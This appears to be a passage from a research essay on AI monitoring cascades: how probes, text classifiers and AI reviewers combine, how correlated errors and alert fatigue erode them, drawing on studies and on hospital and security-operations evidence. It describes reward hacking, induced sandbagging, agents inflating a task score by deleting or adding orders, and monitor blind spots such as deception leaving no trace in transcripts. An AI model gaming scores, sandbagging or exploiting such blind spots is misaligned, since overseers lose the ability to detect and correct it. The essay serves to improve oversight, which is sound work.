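Anthropic also gives its internal monitors a supporting role. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They fit naturally in a cascade, because explaining selected tokens in a few flagged conversations takes far less computation than explaining every token of all traffic.

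Yet Lindsey's reasons for working on internal monitoring are also reasons to doubt the usual cascade when its AI reviewer reads only text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team therefore worries that monitors which read only a model's output and written reasoning will catch less as models improve. If a probe correctly detects a deception that leaves no trace in the transcript, a reviewer that reads only the transcript will probably find nothing wrong and close the case.

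Requiring a text review to confirm every alert works best when the text contains the evidence, which is also when internal monitors add least. An operator could show the AI reviewer the internal evidence along with the transcript, or send extremely high probe scores to a person even if the AI reviewer disagrees. The second option gives up the principle that probes should never alert people, and its false alerts would count against the same budget.

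### Do AI reviewers remove the burden?

Everything so far has assumed an AI reviewer with a false positive rate of 0.2% on difficult cases. Published tests suggest that so low a rate is hard to reach.

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported on a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in AI agents' logs. It also gave a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The study is almost certainly Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), which matches the report's description of the data, models and detection rates.

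Hall and Thompson used a METR collection of transcripts in which AI agents worked on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour in 2025. Hall and Thompson asked five models, including GPT-5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra, to find the same cases. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do. Researchers had induced most of the sandbagging artificially, typically by telling a model to sabotage the task and then editing that instruction out of its written reasoning.

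Three false alarms for every two catches means that 40% of alerts are real, which is close to Axelsson's standard. The ratio depends heavily on the base rate. An auditor with 98% detection and a 5% false positive rate would produce it at a base rate of about 3.3%. If only ten conversations in a million were bad, the same auditor reading all traffic would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each catch.

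If an auditor with these error rates reviewed the alerts from the probe in the running example, it would send people about 2,500 false alerts and nine real ones each day. Checking them would take 26 full-time reviewers, compared with 500 or more without an AI reviewer, but the daily number of alerts would still be 25 times the budget of 100. The operator could choose a stricter threshold and accept fewer detections, or add another automated stage. That stage could bring the number back to 100 if it wrongly flagged no more than 4% of the cases it received, so a longer chain like OpenAI's may be less excessive than it looks.

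Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors cannot yet feasibly catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. Individual mistakes matter less for an estimate, because an analyst who knows the error rates can subtract the expected false alarms. This works well when the behaviour occurs in 2% of cases, but fails when it occurs in ten cases per million, because an error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false positive rate would shift the estimate by about 100 cases per million.

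METR had noticed other problems when it relied on AI analysis for the Hugging Face investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not have been reliable if the analysing agents had been deceptive themselves. Research cited in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) found that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when these came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

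### Telling cheating from honest failure

Kezendirane's own experiment comes closer to what an AI reviewer faces in a cascade, because many of its harmless cases look like cheating. An AI agent had to match orders with delivery records and could see its score, the share of orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent that copied down a wrong quantity could get the same inflated score. A program labelled each attempt by replaying it, undoing any manipulation and checking whether the score fell, so the labels did not depend on anyone's opinion.

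The main comparison used 60 attempts by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, including 14 with cheating, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. The table shows how several monitors did when all were given the full log with notes on what each action had changed.

| Monitor | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 | 20 |
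| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 6 | 1 |
| Two hand-written rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the instructions for the small model only exchanged misses for false alarms. The more capable model separated cheating from failure better, which supports using a more capable model to review fewer cases. But one false alarm in 35 is a rate of 2.9%, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 15%. Even 1% is five times the 0.2% that the running example allows, and the sample is too small to show whether any of these monitors could reach that limit.

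More evidence did not always help. Adding the notes on what each action had changed raised the small model's false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20 under the second prompt. It also reduced the cheating attempts Gemini caught from 11 to 9 under the first prompt and from 10 to 6 under the second. An operator who plans to give the AI reviewer internal evidence should therefore test whether it improves the verdicts.

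The two rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for the two known ways to cheat. They need almost no compute, and combining them with Gemini caught all 14 cheating attempts with one false alarm among the honest failures. An operator who knows exactly what a form of misconduct looks like in the log can use such a rule to detect it and save the AI reviewer for everything else.

The AI reviewer, Gemini, missed a form of cheating that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. In these scripted cases, the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them to raise the share marked complete. Gemini flagged none of the first five cases and none of 25 more in a repeat of the test. It usually described the extra work correctly but called the task incomplete rather than manipulated, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress.

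With the plain log, the small model flagged all 25 of those and none of 25 honest cases that looked similar. But its explanations described actions that had never happened, so it apparently reached the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. A person who received one of these alerts and checked it against the log would find the explanation false and might well dismiss a real case. With Gemini as the AI reviewer, no person would have received an alert, even if a probe had flagged all 30 cases.

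## Do monitors of the same model make the same mistakes?

Agreement rules, score fusion and cascades did well in the running example partly because the calculations treated the monitors' errors as independent. A second monitor adds much less if the errors are correlated, meaning that the monitors are wrong about the same conversations more often than they would be by chance. Nobody seems to know how correlated the errors of several probes on one model are, but older research on other kinds of detectors gives some idea of what to expect.

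### Why errors might coincide

Probes on the same model read the same activations, so if the model doesn't recognise a harm, none of them can detect it. *Telling FIBS* contains a possible example. It describes probes that detect when a model says something it believes to be false. One test used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. On one of them, the "math-sandbagger", the probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers suspect that this model did not believe it had the goal, so its denial was not a lie. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. If they are right, a second probe for the same kind of lie would have failed too.

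Probes trained on the same conversations also learn the same labelling mistakes and have the same gaps. If the harmless examples include no fiction, every probe may flag a story about a liar as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues found that their generic deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. A change in traffic, such as a new group of users, also affects every monitor at once.

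Two probes on the same model can use different information in its activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones, removed it and searched for another. They found 20 such directions in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. But a story about a liar could still raise the scores along many of these directions, so probes that use different directions may still make the same mistakes.

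### What correlation does to each rule

Suppose two monitors each make an error on a share p of cases. Write 1 when a monitor errs and 0 when it doesn't. Each monitor's results then have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The correlation r is the chance that both err, minus the p² that independence would give, divided by that variance. Rearranging gives

chance that both err = p² + r × p(1 − p)

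If r is 0, this is the independent case, and if r is 1, the monitors always err together.

The formula applies separately to harmless and bad conversations, and a pair of monitors can have a different r for each. For false alarms in the running example, p is 1%. With r = 0.5, the chance that both monitors fire on a harmless conversation is 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099, or 0.505%. The all-agree rule raises about 5,050 false alerts a day, compared with 100 when r = 0. For misses, p is 20%, and with r = 0.5 the chance that both monitors miss a bad conversation is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The any-monitor rule therefore misses 12% of bad conversations, compared with 4% when r = 0.

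Correlation also reduces some errors. When false alarms overlap, the any-monitor rule flags fewer harmless conversations, and when detections overlap, the all-agree rule misses fewer bad ones. The table assumes the same r for harmless and bad conversations.

| Correlation of errors | All-agree: false alerts a day | All-agree: detected, of 10 | Any-monitor: false alerts a day | Any-monitor: detected, of 10 |
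|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.4 | 19,900 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 6.6 | 18,910 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 7.2 | 14,950 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.0 | 10,000 | 8.0 |

At r = 0.5, requiring agreement no longer improves on a single monitor. Under the bell-curve assumption, one monitor with its threshold raised until it gives the same 5,050 false alerts would also catch 7.2 of the ten. The any-monitor rule keeps a small advantage, since the pair catches 8.8 and one monitor allowed the same 14,950 false alerts would catch 8.4.

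The all-agree rule is very sensitive to small correlations because it raises a false alert only when two rare events coincide. A correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible for most purposes, nearly doubles its false alerts, from 100 to 199. The correlation can't fall below about −0.01, because at that point the two monitors have no false alarms in common.

With more than two monitors, a few confusing conversations can keep false alerts from falling below a certain number, however many monitors must agree. Suppose one harmless conversation in a thousand triggers every monitor, and all other false alarms are independent. The correlation between any two monitors is then only about 0.1, but the 3-of-4 rule gives about 1,000 false alerts a day, compared with four if all errors were independent. Requiring ten monitors to agree would still leave about 1,000.

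### Correlated scores and correlated alerts

Researchers often report the correlation between monitors' scores, which can be very different from the correlation between their alerts. If scores on harmless conversations follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, false alarms at the 1% threshold have a correlation of only about 0.12. The all-agree rule would then give about 1,300 false alerts a day. Misses are more common, so the same score correlation gives them a higher correlation of about 0.3, and almost 9% of bad conversations get past both monitors.

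Monitors may give extreme scores on the same conversation more often than they would if their scores followed bell curves with the same correlation. A few strange conversations that push every score very high would barely change the correlation over a million conversations, but they could account for most of the joint false alarms.

Fusion's detection rate depends on how correlated the scores are. When two scores have a correlation of 0.5, their sum has a standard deviation of √3 (1.73), compared with √2 (1.41) when they are uncorrelated. Keeping false alerts within 100 a day then requires raising the threshold to 3.72 × 1.73, or 6.44. That is slightly above the average sum for bad conversations, 6.34, so fusion detects 48% of them instead of 78%.

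The next table gives every rule the same budget of 100 false alerts a day, with thresholds adjusted to the correlation.

| Correlation of scores | One monitor | Any-monitor | All-agree | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 41% | 64% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 36% | 42% | 48% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

Fusion is still the best rule at a correlation of 0.5, but its lead over a single monitor shrinks from 49 percentage points to 19.

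### Alert surges

Two monitors with a 1% false positive rate together produce about 20,000 individual alerts a day on average, whether or not their errors are correlated. But correlation can concentrate those alerts in the same conversations and on the same days.

Suppose each monitor's false positive rate is 0.5% on nine days out of ten and 5.5% on the tenth, perhaps because a hacking story is in the news and many people ask about it. The average is still 1%, but a single monitor would give 5,000 false alerts on a quiet day and 55,000 on the busy one.

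Even if the two monitors err independently within each day, an all-agree rule would give 25 false alerts on each quiet day and 3,025 on the busy day. The average is 325 a day, more than three times the number expected if their errors were independent over the whole period, although the correlation over that period is only 0.02. A team that can review 100 alerts a day would have spare time on the nine quiet days and then get a month's work on the busy one. Setting the threshold for the busy day would prevent this backlog, but the monitors would then miss more on the quiet days.

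A general formula shows how little correlation a surge requires. Let c be the correlation between false alarms on any two conversations from the same day. If N harmless conversations pass a monitor, the variance of the day's false alerts is

N × p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × c)

The standard deviation of the monitor's 10,000 false alerts is about 100 when c is 0 and about 3,100 when c is 0.001. An operator who estimates the workload from one ordinary day could therefore be badly wrong about the next day's.

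### Programs written separately

Software engineers have long argued about whether separate systems fail independently. In multi-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. Because extra versions were expensive, the method was mostly used in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

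The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

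Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The student programmers seem to have found the same parts of the problem difficult.

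Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misunderstandings. Similarly, if a developer improves each probe until it handles all the familiar harmless prompts, the remaining false alarms could come from prompts that confuse every probe.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. Many pairs of programs never failed together, but one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them and on 613 others. If their failures had been independent, 0.3 joint failures would have been expected. The correlation between their errors was only 0.59, but that is the highest possible value for programs with such different failure rates. If one monitor errs on a share p of cases and another on a larger share q, r can't exceed √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))). For false positive rates of 1% and 5%, the limit is 0.44, so the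 correlation can be moderate even when one monitor repeats all of the other's false alarms.

Advocates of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misstated what they had done. They concluded that reliability may be lower than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless, and they noted that the result might not extend to other programs. The result is still a warning for anyone who combines probes, because probes read the same network and so may have more in common than the students, who shared a specification but worked separately.

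### Antivirus engines and intrusion detectors

An antivirus study by Bishop and colleagues suggests that detectors can make correlated errors and still differ enough to be worth combining. No malware sample escaped more than 14 of the 26 better engines on any day, so any 15 of them together detected every sample. But at least one sample did escape 14. Each engine's average miss rate was below 10%, and even at a full 10%, independent errors would let a sample escape 14 engines in far fewer than one such study in a hundred. The engines' misses were therefore strongly correlated on some samples, yet combining engines still helped a great deal. Even among the hardest tenth of the samples, the engines differed considerably in which ones they missed.

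In more recent simulations, *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) also found that several scanners together detect substantially more malware than one scanner does, and that the best number is three to seven. Both studies concern products from companies that write their own detection rules, which is a more favourable case for combining monitors than several probes from one developer.

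The earlier comparison on university traffic undercounted the alerts shared by the intrusion detectors Snort and Suricata. It found almost none, but Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023) explain in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity in signature-based open-source network intrusion detection systems* that it treated two alerts as the same only if details such as the time and the source port matched. Snort and Suricata often report the same attack at slightly different times or on neighbouring connections, so the method counted many shared alerts as separate. This result is therefore not good evidence that false alarms add up without overlapping.

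The new study matched alerts by the two addresses and the destination port, and used traffic with known attacks. Alerting when either program fired necessarily gave the most detections and false alarms, and requiring both gave the fewest. The detection rate when both were required depended heavily on the weaker program. On one dataset, that rate rose by 36% between the 2019 and 2020 rule sets, largely because Snort's rules had changed. An operator who requires agreement should therefore measure the overlap again after each update to either monitor.

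### Language models

AI reviewers in a cascade may also share mistakes, even if they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

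Models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A developer who buys reviewers from two suppliers could therefore still get two that make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often their answers matched, so these percentages are not values of r. A monitor has only two possible answers, so two monitors that are both wrong about a conversation always match. An operator needs to know how often both are wrong.

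*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It tested fifteen models on legal questions and found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent and each model were right just 70% of the time, a majority of the fifteen would be right about 95% of the time.

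*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 open-weight language models as monitors. Each model scored Python programs for hidden backdoors, which 172 programs had and 1,203 did not. The average correlation between two models' scores on the backdoored programs was about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent monitors from different families. Models from the same family agreed slightly more than models from different families, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

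Competent monitors can have a correlation of 0.58 without sharing most of their errors, because they all give high scores to obvious backdoors. The measurements also cover only bad cases, so they don't show whether the monitors raise false alarms on the same harmless programs.

### What is known about probes

Natarajan and colleagues provide the best figures for probes on a single model. They compared the scores of 16 probes on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was trained with instructions for a different type of deception. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, formed a group with an average correlation of about 0.85. Two other groups had averages of 0.53 and 0.59, and the probe for counterfeiting did not fall into any group.

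If the same correlations held among harmless and bad conversations separately, and the scores followed bell curves, two probes from the most strongly correlated group would give about 4,500 joint false alerts a day at 1% thresholds. Adding their scores would detect 34% of bad conversations within the budget of 100, barely more than the 29% for a single probe. Adding the scores of two probes from the group with a correlation of 0.53 would detect 46%. These estimates may be too pessimistic because Natarajan and colleagues calculated the correlations over honest and deceptive answers together. Two good probes will agree over such a mixture simply because both separate honest answers from deceptive ones.

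One of their examples shows probes making different mistakes. The model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the generic deception probe flagged the answer, while the probe for overt lies correctly did not. An all-agree rule would have avoided that false alarm, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

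Across 2,000 probes, the instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts used for training explained 2.5%. Results on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, were similar. Training the same probe on several layers may therefore be a poor way to get diversity, but this evidence is only suggestive because two probes with the same AUROC can make entirely different errors. The same problem affects the comparison in *Telling FIBS*, where four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models.

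A probe and a text classifier probably differ more than two probes do. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers. This may explain why their probe and classifier together missed fewer attacks than two classifiers together.

The most important number for agreement rules is how often two probes on the same model both raise a false alarm on the same ordinary conversation at a strict threshold. That number is missing, and published studies of probes generally focus on how well each one separates good from bad examples. Without these joint false positive rates, any claim that four probes would produce only four false alerts a day is a guess.

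### Choosing monitors that complement one another

Low correlation alone is a bad reason to choose a monitor. Two monitors that guess at random have uncorrelated errors, but combining them is useless. Jha found that the overall correlation between two monitors' scores on backdoored programs barely predicted how much the pair outperformed the better monitor alone.

To see why, Jha split the correlation into two parts. One came from how easy each backdoor was to detect, estimated from the other monitors' average score, and the rest came from errors the two monitors shared. Pairs with more correlation from ease of detection tended to gain less from being combined, while pairs with more correlation from shared errors tended to gain more. These effects were about equally strong, so they cancelled out. Jha offers no causal explanation for either effect because both are confounded with how good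 the monitors are.

It is safer to measure what a new monitor adds. An operator can start with the best monitor, add each candidate to it in turn, and keep the one that detects the most additional bad cases within the same false-alarm limit. The best pair on one dataset may have done best by luck, so the final test needs fresh data. Gao used a similar comparison to find out what activations contribute, testing one monitor that used only visible text, one that used only activations, and one that used both. In the AgentDojo experiment, the text monitor was deliberately strong and included forecasts from a language model, so that activations would not be credited with information already in the text.

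The right pair of monitors also depends on the rule used to combine them. An agreement rule needs monitors that detect the same bad conversations but raise false alarms on different harmless ones. The any-monitor rule needs monitors that miss different bad conversations, and it flags fewer harmless ones if the monitors' false alarms overlap.

A developer can also try to make the monitors differ on purpose. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for common causes of failure in duplicate systems and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the systems fail separately. For probes, that would mean reading the conversations that set off several of them, finding what those conversations have in common, and adding harmless examples of that kind to the training data. If the cause is in the activations, a text classifier might be a better second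 monitor than another probe.

### A test that would settle most of the dispute

Joint false alarms are easy to measure in the running example because nearly all the traffic is harmless. A developer could run a dozen probes and a text classifier on one day's million conversations, with each threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, and count how often each pair fires on the same conversation. At most ten of those joint alerts would be real, so the developer wouldn't need to label them. The probes should differ in layer, training examples and instructions to show which differences reduce the overlap. Counting by conversation is important because two probes may react to different tokens in the same misleading passage.

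If a typical pair fired together about 100 times, a second probe would remove nearly all false alarms, as supporters of agreement rules claim. If the count were about 5,000, the operator might do just as well by raising the threshold of one probe. Random variation in a count of 100 is only about 10, so a single day of data would be enough to detect even a correlation of 0.01. The developer would still need several weeks of data to detect surges, and would need to repeat the count at the thresholds used in practice, because overlap can change at more extreme scores.

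Joint misses are much harder to measure. With 100 known bad conversations, two monitors that each miss 20% would both miss about 4 on average if their errors are independent, 7 if the correlation is 0.2, and 12 if it is 0.5. Random variation of two or three cases would make it very difficult to tell independent errors from a correlation of 0.2. Three such monitors with independent errors would all miss the same conversation less than once on average.

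In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that when lives depend on software and failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot establish that separate versions of a program fail independently. They also argued that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A developer can find out fairly quickly whether several probes share false alarms, but may therefore have to choose a rule for combining them without knowing how often they all miss the same attack.

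## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who answer them?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens an alert about a bad conversation will recognise that the conversation is bad, however many false alerts came before. If that is wrong, the operator can miss a bad conversation even after a monitor flags it. This would affect the any-monitor rule most, because it produces the most false alerts.

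Nobody seems to have measured alert fatigue among people who review AI transcripts, so the evidence has to come from hospitals, security teams and psychology laboratories. Many of these studies only count alarms, so they measure the load but not its effect on people. Studies that compare how people respond after many alarms and after few are more useful, but patients with many alarms differ from patients with few in other ways. Experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers control the alarms, though the participants are often students doing artificial tasks.

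### The number of alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days, 2.56 million in total. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false, so precision was about 11%. A few patients can account for much of such a total. Here, 45% of the alarms they checked came from one patient, whose heartbeat was too faint in most of the recorded signals for the software to count properly.

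In 2010, a patient in an American hospital died after a monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. But a single case can't show whether the staff would have responded if there had been fewer alarms that day.

Staff may put up with frequent alarms because they expect few misses in return, but frequent alarms don't always mean few misses. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a model in Epic's hospital records software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Only about 12%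 of the flagged patients had it.

Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the earlier version of the sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an updated version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four American health systems, but it still had low precision and produced many alerts. The measured precision depends on the alarm unit. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the updated version had a precision of 14.5% when they counted each patient once and 4% when they counted every prediction. If the software repeats its alert whenever it updates a patient's score, the precision that staff experience will be closer to 4%.

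### Responses after many alarms

Some of the most detailed hospital evidence comes from video that Bonafide and colleagues (2015) recorded of 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to return, or at least look in, after an alarm that might signal a threat to the child's life. They also counted the useless alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours, meaning those that called for no treatment or consultation, even if the reading was correct.

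| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw response times on the ward show a more uneven pattern than the model does. After 80 or more useless alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after the fewest useless alarms. But they took almost an hour to answer three-quarters of them, compared with 18 minutes after the fewest. They seem to have answered many alarms as quickly as ever and left others for a very long time, which an average response time could hide.

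The study can't show that the useless alarms caused the delay, because it was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. A nurse may also know that a particular baby kicks its sensor loose every few minutes, in which case a slow response is reasonable. Only 1% of the ward alarms required any action. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a later study by Bonafide's group that found similar conditions. The average response took over ten minutes, and fewer than 1% of alarms required action.

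Staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed severe alarms almost as quickly when alarms were more frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from two months. Staff typically confirmed a severe alarm in 11 seconds and a less severe one in 132 seconds. When there were 128 more alarms an hour, they took one second longer to confirm severe alarms and about 27 seconds longer to confirm less severe ones. The monitors used a different sound for each level of severity, so staff could keep answering severe alarms quickly by leaving the others longer. Johansson and colleagues did not know which alarms were false or how many each nurse had heard.

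Transcript review is more like a doctor reading a text alert and accepting or dismissing it than like answering a beeping monitor. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

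If the 30% drop were causal and the same at every level, clinicians would accept the most reminders in total at about three per visit. A fourth would lower acceptance of the other three by enough to cancel the gain. The median clinician received 3.2. The data don't establish this effect, though, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. They also didn't judge whether clinicians were right to dismiss the reminders. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians dismissed later repeats 88% of the time, and many of those decisions were probably correct.

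Ancker and colleagues found that the number of patients and visits a clinician had made no difference to their responses, which suggests that a heavy workload alone doesn't cause people to ignore alerts. They also found no general decline in responses to six new reminders in the months after launch. Only responses to a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because patients were getting vaccinated elsewhere. The earlier research they cite is mixed. Responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and in a trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut the odds that people remembered the content by 41%. But a review of prescribing alerts found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors dismissed.

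The disagreement may arise partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out. Many studies rely on questionnaires. A survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Self-reports can also mislead. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. An operator that asked its reviewers about fatigue could therefore get the most reassuring answers from those who had stopped relying on the monitors.

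### Experiments on precision and rarity

Laboratory experiments give better evidence that false alarms change behaviour. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty and colleagues (1995) interrupted people doing a tracking task with warnings, and varied the share that were true. People took longer to respond when fewer warnings were true.

People may also ignore some alarms. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants answered about the same share of alarms as the share that were true. This behaviour, called probability matching, is a poor policy when all the alarms look alike. If a miss is much worse than a wasted check, the best policy is to answer every alarm, and otherwise it may be to answer none. Matching at a precision of 6% would mean ignoring 94% of the real alerts.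 The laboratory alarms were true far more often than that, so the figure only illustrates how much an operator could miss.

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when no alarm sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested both in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They gave 32 students a tracking task and a second task with an automated aid that monitored for faults. An aid that raised false alarms hurt the students' overall performance more than one that missed faults. False alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to lower only reliance. A person who stops trusting an aid can sometimes watch the instruments instead. Reviewers of a million conversations a day can't check them all themselves, so nothing makes up for their lower compliance.

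The rarity of a target can make people miss it even when no alarms are involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, people gave up searching sooner.

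This result could change the comparison between rules for combining monitors, because each rule produces a different mix of real and false alerts. In the running example, 0.08% of one monitor's alerts are real, compared with 6% when two independent monitors must agree. If reviewers missed 30% of the 8 bad conversations in the first queue and 16% of the 6.4 in the second, which are the closest figures from the experiment, they would find 5.6 with one monitor and 5.4 with two. Requiring agreement would then lose 0.2 detections a day, instead of the 1.6 it would lose if reviewers missed nothing.

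The comparison is rough. Real cases make up a much smaller share of the single monitor's queue than of anything Wolfe and colleagues tested, so reviewers might miss more than 30% of them. They might also miss fewer, because a transcript reviewer has several minutes and may know which passage set off the monitor, while people in the experiment looked at each image briefly.

### Wrong alerts and correct but harmless ones

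Security operations centres, the teams that check alerts about attacks on an organisation's computers, have a workload much like the one a transcript reviewer would face. Researchers have disagreed about whether false positives trouble these teams. Analysts interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) did not consider them a significant problem. But of the 20 practitioners surveyed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

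Alahmadi and colleagues then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, and their answers explain part of the contradiction. Analysts use "false positive" both for false alarms, where the tool reports an event that did not happen, and for benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the event has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java on a machine where the company has decided to keep it. The 99% in the paper's title is one analyst's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that it mostly referred to benign triggers.

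It can be hard to decide which kind an alert is. One analyst described a customer that sold furniture, including a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The rule had matched the words correctly, but a better rule would not have set off the alarm.

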